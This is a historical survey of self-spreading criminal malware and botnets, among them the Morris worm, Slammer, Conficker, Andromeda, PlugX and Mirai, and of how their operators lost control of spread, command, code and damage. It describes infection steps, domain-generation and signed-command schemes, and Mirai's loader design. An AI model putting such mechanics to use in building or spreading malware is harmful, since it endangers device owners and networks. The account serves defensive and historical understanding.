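# Loss of control over self-spreading criminal malware and botnets

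## Worms, botnets and the ways an operator loses control

Malware is software that runs against the computer owner's interests. Much of it spreads only when somebody opens an attachment or plugs in an infected drive. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without a person's help. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, distinguished worms from viruses, which attach themselves to other programs and run only when those programs do.

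Some malware also lets someone other than the owner control the infected device remotely. A device controlled this way is a bot, and a network of bots is a botnet. Bots usually get their instructions from a command server, a computer they contact at intervals. The instructions may be to send spam, steal passwords, or join a DDoS attack, which floods a target with traffic from many devices until it stops working. The operator is the person or group that releases the malware and intends to direct it, though they may not have written it. A worm is one way to build a botnet, but worms can also spread without a command server, and many botnets were built with malware sent as ordinary email attachments.

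Criminals who make money from a botnet have good reason to keep control of it. But since the late 1980s, people have released code that spread further than they planned, did harm they did not intend, or ended up under someone else's control.

### One infection cycle

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that went through nearly the same steps as its successors. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reconstructed those steps from the program.

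The Morris worm found targets by reading the files in which its host kept the names of other machines, adding the gateways of the local network, and shuffling the list. Morris had given it four ways to break in. A debugging option in the mail program sendmail accepted commands in place of an address. The finger program, which looks up information about users, had room for 512 bytes of input, and the worm sent 536; the extra bytes overwrote memory so that the machine ran the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, trying the user's own name first and later a list of 432 words. Finally, it took advantage of machines that accepted logins from trusted neighbours without a password.

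To install itself, Morris's worm first sent the victim machine a 99-line program, which the victim compiled and ran. This program fetched the main worm from the attacking machine. The worm then loaded itself into memory and deleted its files from the disk. A modern bot would next report to its command server. The closest Morris's worm came to this step was that it was meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley about once in every fifteen infections, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything. The new copy then drew up its own list of targets and repeated the cycle.

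### Five things an operator can lose

An operator has lost control when he can no longer decide one or more of the following:

- Spread: how many devices the code reaches, and whose they are.
- Command: who gives the infected devices their orders.
- Source code: who holds the program's text and can alter it to make a variant.
- Damage: what the code does to machines and networks, including harm that nobody designed.
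- Stopping: when the spreading ends and the last copies cease to run.

An operator can lose one kind of control and keep the others. He may still command the infected machines but be unable to stop the malware from spreading, or police may seize his command server while thousands of copies continue to search for machines to infect. An operator can also give up control deliberately, as Mirai's developers did in 2016 when they published the source code of their botnet program for cameras and routers. A deliberate release still counts as a loss of control here because nobody can reverse it.

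### When an infection grows and when it dies out

A short equation, borrowed from the study of epidemics, covers the first and last items on the list:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

I is the number of infected devices, and N is the number of vulnerable devices, including those already infected. The infection rate b is how many others one infected device infects per unit of time while nearly all the targets are still clean. Owners remove the infection at rate c, so if an infection lasts two days on average, c is 0.5 per day. The term (1 − I/N) is the share of vulnerable devices that are not infected. As that share falls, more attacks hit devices that already carry a copy of the worm.

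At the start the bracket is close to one, so the infection grows if b is larger than c and dies out if b is smaller. When it grows, each infected device infects more than one other on average before its owner cleans it, and the number of infected devices initially doubles every ln 2/(b − c) units of time. The infection eventually levels off at I = N(1 − c/b). If b is 2 a day and c is 0.5 a day, for example, it settles at three-quarters of all vulnerable devices. It stays there even though owners clean infected machines after two days on average, because a cleaned machine can be infected again unless someone patches it.

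Patching works better than cleaning because it lowers N, the number of vulnerable machines. Against a worm that picks addresses at random, patching also lowers b, because each copy takes longer to hit a vulnerable machine.

The model is crude because it assumes that all devices are equally easy to reach and that b is constant, and neither is true of real networks. It does show that the operator chooses the code, but b and N depend on other people's machines. He may learn their values only by releasing the worm.

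SQL Slammer, the extreme case, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch had existed since the previous year. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red, a large worm of 2001. Code Red spread more slowly because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. All of Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its bandwidth allowed.

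With c practically zero, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds makes b equal to ln 2/8.5, or 0.08 a second, which is 4.9 a minute. The rate of seven a minute that Moore and colleagues give is the number of doublings in a minute. The scanning figures give a similar result. An average copy sent about 4,000 packets a second to random addresses. At least 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so a copy hit one every 14 seconds, close to the 12 seconds that the doubling time implies.

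To reduce the number of machines infected with Slammer, administrators would have had to clean each one within about 12 seconds of infection. Many sites were blocking the worm's packets within the hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. But Slammer had reached over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in ten minutes, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the filters "did nothing to limit the worm's spread". The worm's own traffic slowed it, because after about three minutes its copies were sending a combined 55 million packets a second and competing for the same bandwidth.

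Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but it knocked out part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. Nobody has identified the author, so nobody knows whether he wanted this much disruption. His wishes would have made little difference after release, because even an author with a working command channel would have had only two or three minutes to notice and act. Writing the worm didn't take exceptional skill either. Moore and colleagues found that the author had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and had made mistakes in the random-number generator.

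### Sinkholes, kill switches and takedowns

Besides patching and cleaning, defenders have some quicker instruments, and these act on different kinds of control.

A sinkhole is a server run by defenders that receives the traffic infected devices send to their command server. Bots often find the command server by looking up a domain name. The company that administers the name can point it at the sinkhole instead, either voluntarily or under a court order, and the bots then report there. The operator loses command of them, and the defenders get a list of infected addresses and can warn the owners. But the malware is still on every device, so a worm that spreads without orders keeps spreading. A sinkhole changes nothing in the equation until the warnings raise c.

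A kill switch is a condition built into code, by design or by accident, that makes the code stop. It can bring b to zero for every copy at once, as happened in 2017 when a researcher registered a web address that the WannaCry worm was checking. But it works only on copies that meet the condition. Code Red's author had set it to stop spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July 2001, but infected machines whose clocks were wrong kept running it until 1 August, when it was programmed to start spreading again. A defender who takes the program apart may also find the kill switch and use it before the operator does. The operator can guard against this by making the code accept only a stop order signed with a secret key, but he has to build that in before release and keep the key.

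In a takedown, police and their partners seize command servers and, if they can, arrest the people behind them, often in several countries on the same day. This also cuts off the operator's control but leaves the malware on infected devices. Where the law permits, police have used a seized server to send the bots an uninstall command. Otherwise, the takedown may leave an orphaned botnet, a set of infected devices that keep running the malware, and sometimes spreading it, after the operator has gone.

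### The Morris worm

Morris had none of these instruments, and he had deliberately disabled the closest thing to one. According to the appeal ruling in his case, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he aimed to demonstrate how poor security on the network was. He sought no profit, and the worm did not destroy files or send stolen data anywhere. Spafford, writing before the trial, thought it odd that so many people claimed to know Morris's motive when he had not explained it, and noted that the code had no mechanism to halt its spread. Whatever Morris's reasons, the design shows that he wanted the worm to spread widely and stay unnoticed.

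Many copies of the worm on one machine would slow it down and reveal the infection, so Morris had each copy test whether another was already running. He then realized that an administrator could make a machine immune by running a program that always answered yes, so he decided that the worm would copy itself onto the machine one time in seven despite a yes. In the code that Spafford examined, each new copy instead had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the test and taking no part in any later one. Spafford called such copies "immortal", though shutting the machine down still killed them. Administrators typically did this every week or two, and Morris counted on it to clear away the surplus copies.

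Whether this was enough depended on how often new copies arrived. If r copies an hour reach a machine that runs for T hours between shutdowns, and the test otherwise works perfectly, the machine ends up with one ordinary copy and about rT/7 immortal ones. At one arrival a day, a week would add a single extra copy, which nobody would have noticed. The real rate was far higher. Spafford records that one machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts, all from Cornell, between midnight and 7:30 in the morning, or about 30 an hour. Had every attempt succeeded, the machine would have held some 32 immortal copies by 7:30 and 720 after a week, if it could have kept running that long. Some attempts would have failed, so the count is only a rough guide, but a better ratio would not easily have rescued the plan, since even one in seventy would have left 72 copies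 after a week.

The worm's test for other copies of itself on the same machine did not work perfectly. Eichin and Rochlis, who took the program apart at MIT, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that copies starting within 5 to 20 seconds of each other could miss one another. On a slow machine, the exchange between two copies could also time out, in which case both carried on, so the safeguard was weakest on machines that were already overloaded. Even a copy that lost the test did not stop until it had gone through its list of targets and tried the obvious passwords. A machine with several copies also attacked its neighbours faster than a machine with one, which increased the rate at which new copies arrived on every machine.

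Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide the connection with Cornell. Just before midnight it reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah. Within the hour, that machine's load (the number of processes waiting to run) climbed to 100, when below 10 was normal for that time of night. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

The number of machines the worm infected is uncertain. Eichin and Rochlis trace the usual figure of 6,000 to colleagues who told a television crew that perhaps a tenth of MIT's 2,000 machines had the worm. This was "a pure guess", but reporters applied the same fraction to the 60,000 computers then on the Internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that there was no official count and cited a Harvard researcher who had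 asked around the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5 per cent, or under 3,000, is consistent with this. The lower range seems better supported. The cost was also poorly known, and the same Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million.

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected and telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists, with three steps for stopping the worm. The advice was good, and one step closed the hole in the finger program, which, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew, no defender had yet found. But administrators across the country were switching off their mail to keep the worm out, and a computer that should have forwarded the message was offline for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay before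 it reached MIT at 26 hours, although the time stamps they reprint suggest about fifty. Morris could not reach the copies themselves, so he could only ask people to remove them, and the request had to travel over the network the worm had clogged.

People other than its author stopped the worm. A group at Berkeley posted a first fix before six on the morning after its release and further patches over the next two days. Staff at Purdue University found that creating a directory called "sh" in the right place prevented the worm from installing itself. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release, though monitors kept recording attempts from stray copies until early December.

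By then Morris was also no longer the only person with source code for the worm. A worm delivers a working copy of itself to every victim, and teams at MIT and Berkeley had turned theirs back into readable source by Friday morning. The MIT group kept its version private, fearing that somebody would add a destructive line or two and release it again. Spafford thought this could only delay such a release, because by 8 December he knew of at least eleven reconstructions and was sure that there were ten times as many, finished or under way.

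A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause the losses as well as to access the machines. The Second Circuit rejected this in 1991, holding that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access and not to the damage. It was therefore no defence that the worm had done more than he intended.

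## Conficker and other botnets left running without an operator

Morris could not send commands to his worm. Twenty years later, the operators of Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, had a command channel that outsiders could not easily use. They revised the worm's code four times in less than five months, partly to protect that channel, but still lost control of most of the botnet. The worm was still running on hundreds of thousands of machines ten years after their last known command.

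### How Conficker spread

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft issued an unscheduled patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers. An attacker could run code on a computer without a password by sending it a specially built request. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, cite reports that Chinese hackers were selling a tool to exploit the flaw in September for $37.80. Conficker appeared on 20 November, four weeks after the patch. The journalist Mark Bowden (2012), in *Worm*, recounts that none of 37 antivirus products recognized the first copy to reach Porras's laboratory at SRI International, a research institute in California.

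Each copy picked internet addresses at random and sent them the request. A vulnerable machine then fetched the worm from the attacking machine, installed it as a Windows service and started scanning too. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that for most of 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the addresses that SRI monitored. The number began to rise at six in the evening and reached 115,000 by nine the next morning, a 38-fold increase in 15 hours, or a doubling every 2.9 hours. Conficker must have grown faster than this, because older worms accounted for most of the first 3,000. Its spread was still slow compared with Slammer's, and its operators had time to watch and react.

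Conficker's creators responded with version B, released on 29 December, which also copied itself to USB drives and to shared folders with passwords such as "123456", so it could reach computers that the network attack could not. One security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch against that attack in January 2009, and many people with pirated copies of Windows avoided updates.

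The first version of Conficker, A, skipped Ukrainian addresses and shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, so some analysts suspected that its operators lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. Version B dropped the keyboard check. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, later sorted the infections by network. Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP* reported 419 affected networks in Ukraine, behind only Russia and the United States.

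### Daily domain names and signed orders

Botnets of the time typically looked for their command server at a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker instead used domain generation, in which bots calculate new names every day. Each copy got the date from a large website such as Google, fed it into a random-number generator, and turned the output into 250 strings of letters with endings such as .com or .org. Copies with the same date and version produced the same list. Version A tried all the names every three hours and downloaded a program if any site offered one.

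This favoured the operators, who needed to register only one of each day's 250 names to reach their bots, while defenders had to control all of them. But anyone who had reverse-engineered the worm could also calculate the lists in advance. The security firm Symantec pointed out that most of the names were available, so a rival could register one and try to steal the botnet.

The operators had prepared for this with a digital signature. Before releasing a program to the bots, they computed its hash M, a 512-bit number that changes if anybody alters the program. They encrypted the program with M as the password and attached the signature

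Sig = M^d mod N

Every copy of the worm contained the number N and a public exponent e, but only the operators had the secret exponent d. A bot calculated Sig^e mod N to recover M, used M to decrypt the program, and ran the program only if its hash matched M. Without d, a rival could not produce a signature that passed this test.

Defenders could not produce a validly signed update either, so they had no simple way to order the bots to uninstall the worm. There may have been a harder way, since the original version of *KYE Conficker*, a paper by volunteer researchers at the Honeynet Project, explained flaws in the worm that an outsider could have exploited.

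### What the Conficker Working Group stopped

At first a few researchers registered the domain names by hand. One of them, Rick Wesson, paid with his own credit card, as Bowden said in PBS NewsHour's *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm*. They knew that this could fail for lack of money. Late in 2008, just after the servers controlling a spam botnet called Srizbi went offline, the security firm FireEye had registered the domain names that the botnet used to find its operators. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the operators took the botnet back.

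The Conficker Working Group formed in late January and February 2009, bringing together Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics, the companies that run domain endings, and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. The cost of registering domains stopped being an obstacle because ICANN waived its fees and most registrars charged nothing. Members calculated the upcoming lists of domain names, registered or blocked the names, and pointed them at sinkholes. When the group went public on 12 February, it held every Conficker name for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of whoever was behind the worm.

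Conficker's operators answered within days with a version called B++, which could receive updates without contacting a domain. Version C followed by early March. It generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than a hundred domain endings, many of them run by national registries that had never worked together in an emergency. Each copy tried only 500 of the names a day, so a single registered name would have reached 1 per cent of the bots that day. But copies of C could also pass signed programs directly to each other, so those bots might have been enough to supply the rest. Some members of the group thought the 50,000 names were a decoy and this peer-to-peer channel was the real threat.

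To upgrade older copies to version C, the operators still needed to control one of the domain names those copies contacted. Some machines upgraded on 5 March. More followed after the Conficker Working Group mistakenly left two names unregistered on 10 and 17 March (the Rendon Group elsewhere counts three). In all, nearly a million computers moved to version C. The operators needed only a few errors from the group, which had to deal with hundreds of names a day and consisted mostly of volunteers with other jobs.

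The group then persuaded most of the national registries to block version C's domain names before 1 April, when the new lists came into use. Newspapers and television had warned of a possible catastrophe on that date, but none occurred. On 7 April the operators sent out version E through the peer-to-peer channel, which the domain blocking did not affect.

The blocking held for the older versions, and the operators sent them nothing more. But these copies kept spreading without orders, and the group had barely raised the rate at which owners removed them. Symantec estimated in May 2009 that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some for the second time. If about five million machines were infected and the total was steady, roughly 1 per cent were being cleaned or replaced each day, and an average infection lasted about 100 days. The group's members told the Rendon Group that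 they had succeeded in keeping the operators out, but they described the cleanup of infected machines with phrases like "absolute failure".

### How many machines

The figure of five million is uncertain because the sinkholes recorded internet addresses rather than individual computers. Many providers give a customer a new address every few days or even hours, so one infected laptop can be counted many times. In an office, dozens of machines may share one address and be counted as one.

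By March 2009, Porras and colleagues had recorded 4.7 million IP addresses infected with Conficker A and 6.7 million with Conficker B. They estimated that fewer than one million machines with version A and fewer than three million with version B were active at any one time, and thought the figures in the press were probably too high. F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, had estimated a peak of 15 million machines. A year after the outbreak, the Working Group estimated that five to thirteen million computers were infected, behind about six million IP addresses.

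*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) shows that estimates of Conficker's size can vary greatly with the period over which addresses are counted. The sinkholes logged 223 million different addresses in 2009. To limit double counting, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses seen in each hour. A peak of a few million machines seems the safest estimate, and totals above ten million depend heavily on how many computers are assumed to share each address.

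### Whether Conficker was too conspicuous to use

In 2019 Bowden offered an explanation for why Conficker's operators had done so little with the infected machines. Bekker (2019) reports in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* that Bowden drew on a 2015 article in a restricted US government journal. Bowden wrote that most experts now blamed Ukrainian criminals who had wanted a platform for theft and "succeeded beyond all expectation, or desire". The worm's growth alarmed security experts worldwide, and it became "too hot to use".

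The Rendon Group found no new version and no new orders after April 2009, and it thought that the operators had not tried their hardest to beat the Working Group. Blocked domains can explain why the operators never used versions A and B again, but not why they sent no new orders to version C. They could still reach that version through its peer-to-peer channel, and it was present at 300,000 to 400,000 IP addresses as late as December 2009. Fear of attention and loss of interest are both plausible reasons.

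Conficker's operators did use the botnet when it was most conspicuous, releasing version E a week after the media frenzy of 1 April. Version E installed Waledac, a program that sends spam and steals data, and a fake antivirus product that showed constant warnings until the user paid about $50. Other people had written Waledac, and version E removed itself on 3 May, so the operators had probably rented out the botnet for a month. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* notes that version E left the peer-to-peer network in place when it removed itself.

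An earlier attempt to make money may have failed because of a simple blunder. Version A made every infected machine try to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, a site that paid commission for spreading fake antivirus software. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that at least 179,000 addresses sent TrafficConverter.biz 83 million requests in twelve hours on 24 November 2008, and that the page they requested did not exist. Even if it had, so many downloads at once would probably have crashed the site. But the operators, or a competitor of the site, may have meant to swamp it.

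The 2011 arrests came too late to explain why Conficker's operators went quiet. In June 2011 Ukraine's security service carried out 19 raids against a gang that had taken $72 million with fake antivirus software, and said the gang had used Conficker. *Ukraine disrupts 72m Conficker hacking* (2011) reports that the Ukrainians questioned 16 people and that Latvian police arrested two. The FBI said only that a Conficker variant seemed to have been "one of the delivery mechanisms", but Asghari and colleagues write that close to a million users bought the product that Conficker installed. Their number appears to be the FBI's figure of 960,000 victims for the whole scheme, regardless of how the software reached them.

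US courts later dealt with people who had handled the gang's payments, including Mikael Sallnert, a Swede who was sentenced to 48 months in prison (US Justice Department, *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*). These cases support Bowden's view that criminals, not a government, used Conficker, but they do not establish who wrote it. His claim about motive is weaker. Attention probably kept the operators from using the botnet for long, but they did use it, and the Working Group had already cut them off from most of it.

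### What was left years later

Because Conficker had no operator, researchers could use it to measure how quickly people clean infected machines when no attacker is working against them. Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to fit a curve to the rise and decline of infections in each of 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had national programmes that warned owners through their internet providers and helped them remove malware, but these had no visible effect on how fast Conficker declined. Differences in unlicensed software use and general technical development explained much more of the variation between countries. The worm seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers.

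Asghari and colleagues also found an overlap between Conficker and GameOver Zeus infections, and the operators of GameOver Zeus were very active. A computer that has carried an old worm for five years is probably open to newer malware too. Even so, some providers may have seen little reason to bother customers about a botnet that nobody controlled.

Bekker gives an estimate of up to 500,000 infected machines in mid-2019. The newest figure is weaker evidence: in an article for the trade site Smarter MSP, Johanns mentions an estimate of 150,000 detections a month in September 2020, mostly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines. Security software can detect one copy repeatedly or block a copy before it runs, so the number of detections can differ from the number of infected machines, and the two figures can't be used to measure a change in infections.

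### Who can take over an orphaned botnet

Conficker was hard to steal because it accepted only digitally signed commands. Many other botnets accept commands from whoever holds the right domain name or server address, so if the operator stops paying for it, someone else can pay for it and take control of the botnet.

Andromeda was a criminal botnet of the 2010s that mainly installed other people's malware. According to the *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report* from the Irish government's National Cyber Security Centre, it distributed about 80 families of malware, and security products found or blocked it on more than a million machines a month. Police in several countries took it down in 2017, but old copies kept contacting domains whose registration had lapsed. In January 2023 the security firm Mandiant reported that another group had re-registered at least three of these domains. Mandiant suspected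 Turla, an espionage group that the US government links to Russia's FSB security service.

One of the infections had begun in December 2021, when somebody at a Ukrainian organization plugged in an infected USB drive. The new owners of the domains first collected information about the computers that connected. In September 2022 they sent spying tools to selected victims in Ukraine, though Mandiant saw this happen in only one case. The criminals who had built Andromeda had no part in this. The spies didn't have to break in because the computers were already infected, and an investigator who found Andromeda on a machine could easily have mistaken it for a leftover criminal infection.

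Defenders can also take over an abandoned command address, as happened with PlugX, an espionage tool rather than criminal malware like the other cases here. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda released a version that copied itself through USB drives. The US Justice Department says that the Chinese government paid the group to develop this version. The group later abandoned the command server, but the worm continued to spread. All the copies contacted a single IP address, which the French security firm Sekoia acquired for $7 in September 2023. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted Sekoia's sinkhole every day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months. As with Conficker, the larger total is not a reliable measure of the number of infected machines.

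Some abandoned botnets are small. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) describes how researchers registered a command domain of the Wainscot malware after noticing that it was available. In two months, only one infected machine contacted the domain.

### Cleaning other people's machines

PlugX contained a command to delete itself, and Sekoia found that its sinkhole could send this command. Sekoia did not send it on its own authority, because that would have meant running commands on thousands of strangers' computers. In the United States, for example, the statute used against Morris could have applied even if Sekoia meant well. Sekoia instead offered the removal method to national authorities and let each decide for its own country.

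In July 2024 the Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie began removing PlugX remotely from about 3,000 machines in France. In August the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last one expired in January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Since 2016, US rules have allowed one judge to authorize such an operation against a botnet across many court districts, but not on computers abroad. Removing a botnet from more than 170 countries therefore requires many separate decisions, under laws that may not provide for them.

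Even with permission, removal is risky because whoever sends the command cannot see what else a machine is doing, and the machine may be running hospital equipment or a factory. The FBI first tested the PlugX command to check that it did not disturb legitimate functions. That command cleaned only the computer, so an infected USB drive could bring the worm back. Sekoia had also worked out a way to clean the drives, but this would have meant altering devices that held people's files, and it could not have reached drives that were not plugged in.

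A worm could remove malware without anyone having to find each infected machine. Somebody tried this in 2003 with Welchia, which broke in through the same flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster and installed the missing patch. Welchia's author had no more control over where it spread than Blaster's author did. Scientific American's *What Conficker Reveals about Internet Crime*, which mistakenly calls the worm Waledac, describes how it clogged networks and restarted computers without their owners' consent.

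Most clean-up therefore still depends on telling owners that their machines are infected. The Irish centre passes on lists of machines that have contacted a sinkhole, including machines from botnets that police dismantled years ago. It asks the organizations responsible for the machines to disconnect and scan them and, if doubts remain, to reinstall the operating system.

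## Mirai: how it worked and why its authors published it

Mirai's authors posted its source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, when by their own count they still had about 300,000 infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. Conficker's operators, by contrast, had guarded their source code and signing key but still lost most of their botnet.

### The Minecraft business

Paras Jha of New Jersey, Josiah White of Pennsylvania and Dalton Norman of Louisiana were all about 20 years old when they built Mirai. White had been homeschooled and worked in his family's computer repair shop. Greenberg's 2023 Wired feature, *The Mirai Confessions*, recounts that as a teenager White wrote a simple DDoS program and posted it on Hack Forums, a site popular with young hackers, asking only for upvotes. Norman, whom he met there, ran a service that carried out DDoS attacks for a fee. Norman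 had a stutter and had convinced himself he would never get through a job interview.

Jha came to DDoS attacks through Minecraft, a block-building game often played on servers run by independent businesses. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that a large server could earn its owner over $50,000 a month. Players soon went elsewhere if a server was offline, so owners were easy to extort and willing to pay for protection. Jha had worked on such servers and grown tired of the attacks on them. He and White then founded ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection against DDoS attacks.

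ProTraf's owners also carried out attacks. Robert Coelho, vice president of the competitor ProxyPipe, said they repeatedly knocked his company offline in 2015 and that many of his customers moved to ProTraf. Some moved even after he told them who he thought was responsible, because they were losing money.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha admitted that he and his partners built Mirai to attack competitors and people they had grudges against, to rent it out, and to extort protection money from hosting companies. He told Coelho that he rented out parts of the botnet for $5,000 a week and up. One hosting company received a demand for ten bitcoins, then worth about $5,000. The demand would double if the company did not pay within four hours of the start of the attack.

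White had lost control of source code before. He had written parts of Qbot, an earlier botnet program for the same kinds of device, including the part that spread it. He told Krebs that he wrote most of his code for friends, then learned they were reselling it. A former friend also threatened to publish his personal details and send armed police to his home with a fake emergency call. White gave in and published the code. By 2016 many people were running Qbot botnets, which were Mirai's main competitors.

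### How Mirai infected a device

Mirai attacked internet-connected (IoT) devices such as cameras, routers and TV boxes. It looked for devices that accepted logins over Telnet, an old system for typing commands on a remote machine. Many still had their factory user name and password, and on some models the owner could not change the password because it was fixed in the software. *New Variants of Mirai and Analysis* (Ling, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the procedure from the published code.

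Each bot sent connection requests to random internet addresses. When a device answered, the bot tried up to ten logins, each picked at random from a list of 62. If one of the 62 was right, the chance of finding it in a single visit was

1 − (61/62)^10 ≈ 0.15

About 85 per cent of such visits therefore failed, and the device stayed clean until another bot tried it.

When a bot found a working login, it sent the login and the device's address to a report server, which passed them to a loader, a program on a server that the operators ran. The loader, rather than the bot, then infected the device by logging in, identifying its processor, and making it download and run the right version of Mirai. If the device had no download tool, the loader first wrote a tiny one onto it through the Telnet connection.

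The new bot deleted its own file, gave its process a random name, and shut down the services others could use to log in. It also killed competing malware, including Qbot. Then it registered with the command server and scanned for more devices while it waited for attack orders. Each copy reserved a particular network port so that only one could run on a device, which kept devices from filling up with copies the way computers had in 1988.

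Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it. But so many bots were scanning for vulnerable devices that a restarted device could be infected again within minutes (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). Only changing the device's password prevented reinfection.

This design gave Mirai's operators more control over its spread than Morris or Conficker's operators had over theirs, because every new infection went through the Mirai operators' loader. If they had switched it off, the botnet would have stopped growing, and ordinary restarts would have gradually removed the copies already running.

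They also programmed the bots to skip about 340 million addresses, or 8 per cent of the total. These included ranges belonging to the US Department of Defense, the US Postal Service, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and IANA, the body that allocates internet addresses. The most likely reason is that they wanted to avoid attention from the US government and large companies, much as Conficker's first version skipped Ukraine.

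The list limited where bots searched for new devices, but the attacks had no comparable limit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2017), the document charging Jha, Mirai could attack a whole range of addresses at once, and its attacks were large enough to damage many servers near the intended target. After the source code was released, anyone could delete the few lines that contained the exclusions, and the makers of one later variant removed the Defense Department's addresses.

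### Counting the bots

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study by Antonakakis, April and colleagues at universities and internet companies, has the best measurements. It used a network telescope, which recorded the traffic reaching a block of 4.7 million internet addresses from July 2016 to February 2017.

Antonakakis and colleagues identified Mirai's traffic by a quirk in its connection requests. Every connection request contains a sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai used the address it was contacting, written as a number. Other software would produce this match by chance once in 2^32 packets, or about 86 times in the 370 billion packets that the network telescope received. The team found 116.2 billion matches.

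These packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but one device could appear under many addresses over time, as with Conficker. The researchers therefore counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

The first trace of Mirai was a two-hour scan on 1 August 2016 from a single address at DataWagon, a hosting company that used ProTraf's address space. The botnet appeared about 40 minutes after the scan ended. In its first minute, 834 devices started scanning. It had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

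Antonakakis and colleagues report that Mirai initially doubled in size every 75 minutes, but it grew much faster in the first ten minutes. The preliminary scan had probably collected thousands of working logins, which the loader could use all at once. If owners restarted few devices in those first hours, a 75-minute doubling time implies an infection rate b of about 0.55 per hour in the earlier growth equation, or one new infection per bot roughly every 1.8 hours.

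Mirai spread slowly for a worm, at about half the speed of Code Red. The researchers suggest this was because the devices were weak and poorly connected, because guessing passwords took time, or because the loader could not keep up. Most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, compared with about 1.5 million for a machine infected with Slammer.

The slow scanning helped Mirai stay unnoticed. Ling and colleagues simulated it on a network of 65,536 devices and found no congestion under realistic conditions. Connections slowed only when 40 per cent of the simulated devices accepted Telnet connections and half of those were vulnerable. Congestion had exposed the Morris worm and Slammer within hours, but Mirai became widely known only in mid-September, through its attacks.

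For much of September, the botnet held between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. The study's country figures for 21 September imply a total of nearly 330,000, with Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounting for over 40 per cent. The often-quoted peak of 600,000 came at the end of November. By then the source code had been public for two months and other people had added a new way to break into routers, so that figure is a poor measure of the botnet Jha, White and Norman controlled. By late February 2017, the number had fallen to about 100,000.

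### The ten days before the release

On 20 September Mirai bots began flooding KrebsOnSecurity with up to 620 gigabits of traffic a second. This was almost twice the largest attack previously seen by Akamai, which was protecting the site for free. Akamai dropped the site because the attack was causing problems for its paying customers. The site was offline for nearly four days.

Jha blamed one of his customers. He told Coelho that the man was angry about the arrest of two people who ran a DDoS-for-hire service that Krebs had exposed. According to Jha, the man attacked Krebs's site for hours while Jha was away, and Jha blocked further attacks on the site's addresses when he returned. If this is true, Jha lost control of the damage by renting out the botnet, but he could still stop an attack once he noticed it.

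Jha had good reason to play down his part, since he was talking to a man whose company he had just attacked. In his plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, he admitted that customers carried out their attacks with his and his partners' approval. The agreement does not mention the attack on Krebs specifically, so Jha may have approved the rental without knowing the target.

Days later, Coelho cut many of the bots off from their operators. After Mirai knocked ProxyPipe offline for most of a day, he traced the command server to a hosting company in Ukraine. His complaints to the host and to the first companies that connected it to the internet achieved nothing. But Telia Sonera, the fifth provider up the chain, had the server shut down. The attacks on ProxyPipe then shrank to 80 gigabits a second, which the company could handle.

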